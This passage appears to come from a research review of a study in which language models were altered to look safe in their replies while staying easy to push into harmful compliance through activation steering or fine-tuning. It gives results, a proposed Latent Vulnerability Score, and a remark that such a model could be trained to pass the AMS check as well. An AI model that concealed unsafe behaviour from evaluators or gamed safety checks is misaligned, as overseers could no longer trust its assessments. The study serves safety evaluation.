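| Harmful replies after a fixed push of the activations | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Harmful replies after a push optimised for each prompt | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The fixed push is weak evidence because the altered models were trained to respond to it. The optimised push is stronger evidence because the search for it did not use the trained vector, and random pushes of the same size produced harmful replies at most 12% of the time. The altered models also became unsafe sooner when fine-tuned on harmful data from a source not used to build them. The DANGERLENS models with a harmful past showed a milder form of this weakness.

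This is a serious objection to grades based only on replies. It is less conclusive against AMS, RAS and N-GLARE, which were not tested. Jiang and colleagues' probe used activations from the reply, and both versions wrote similar refusals. At the last token of the prompt, the altered models' middle-layer activations resembled those of an openly harmful model. AMS reads that token at similar depths, so it might detect the change if it could compare the altered model with the original. However, someone who knew about AMS could train a model to pass that check too.

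Jiang and colleagues propose grading models by how much safety they lose under a small push. If $S$ is a reward model's harmlessness score, $y$ the normal reply, $y'$ the reply after the push and $\delta$ the push itself, their Latent Vulnerability Score is

$$\text{LVS}=\frac{\max\left(0,\,S(y)-S(y')\right)}{\log(1+\lVert\delta\rVert)+10^{-4}}$$

The median score at the targeted layer was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high for the altered models as for the originals, although the difference for Qwen was not statistically clear. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety left to lose, so the score can be interpreted only alongside ordinary tests of the model's replies. The score also depends on a reward model, which the researchers checked against a judge.

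Jiang and colleagues built their models to have this weakness, so the results don't show how common it is. They also tested four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5 7B complied significantly more often under the harmful push than under a random one (16 of 60 requests versus 8).
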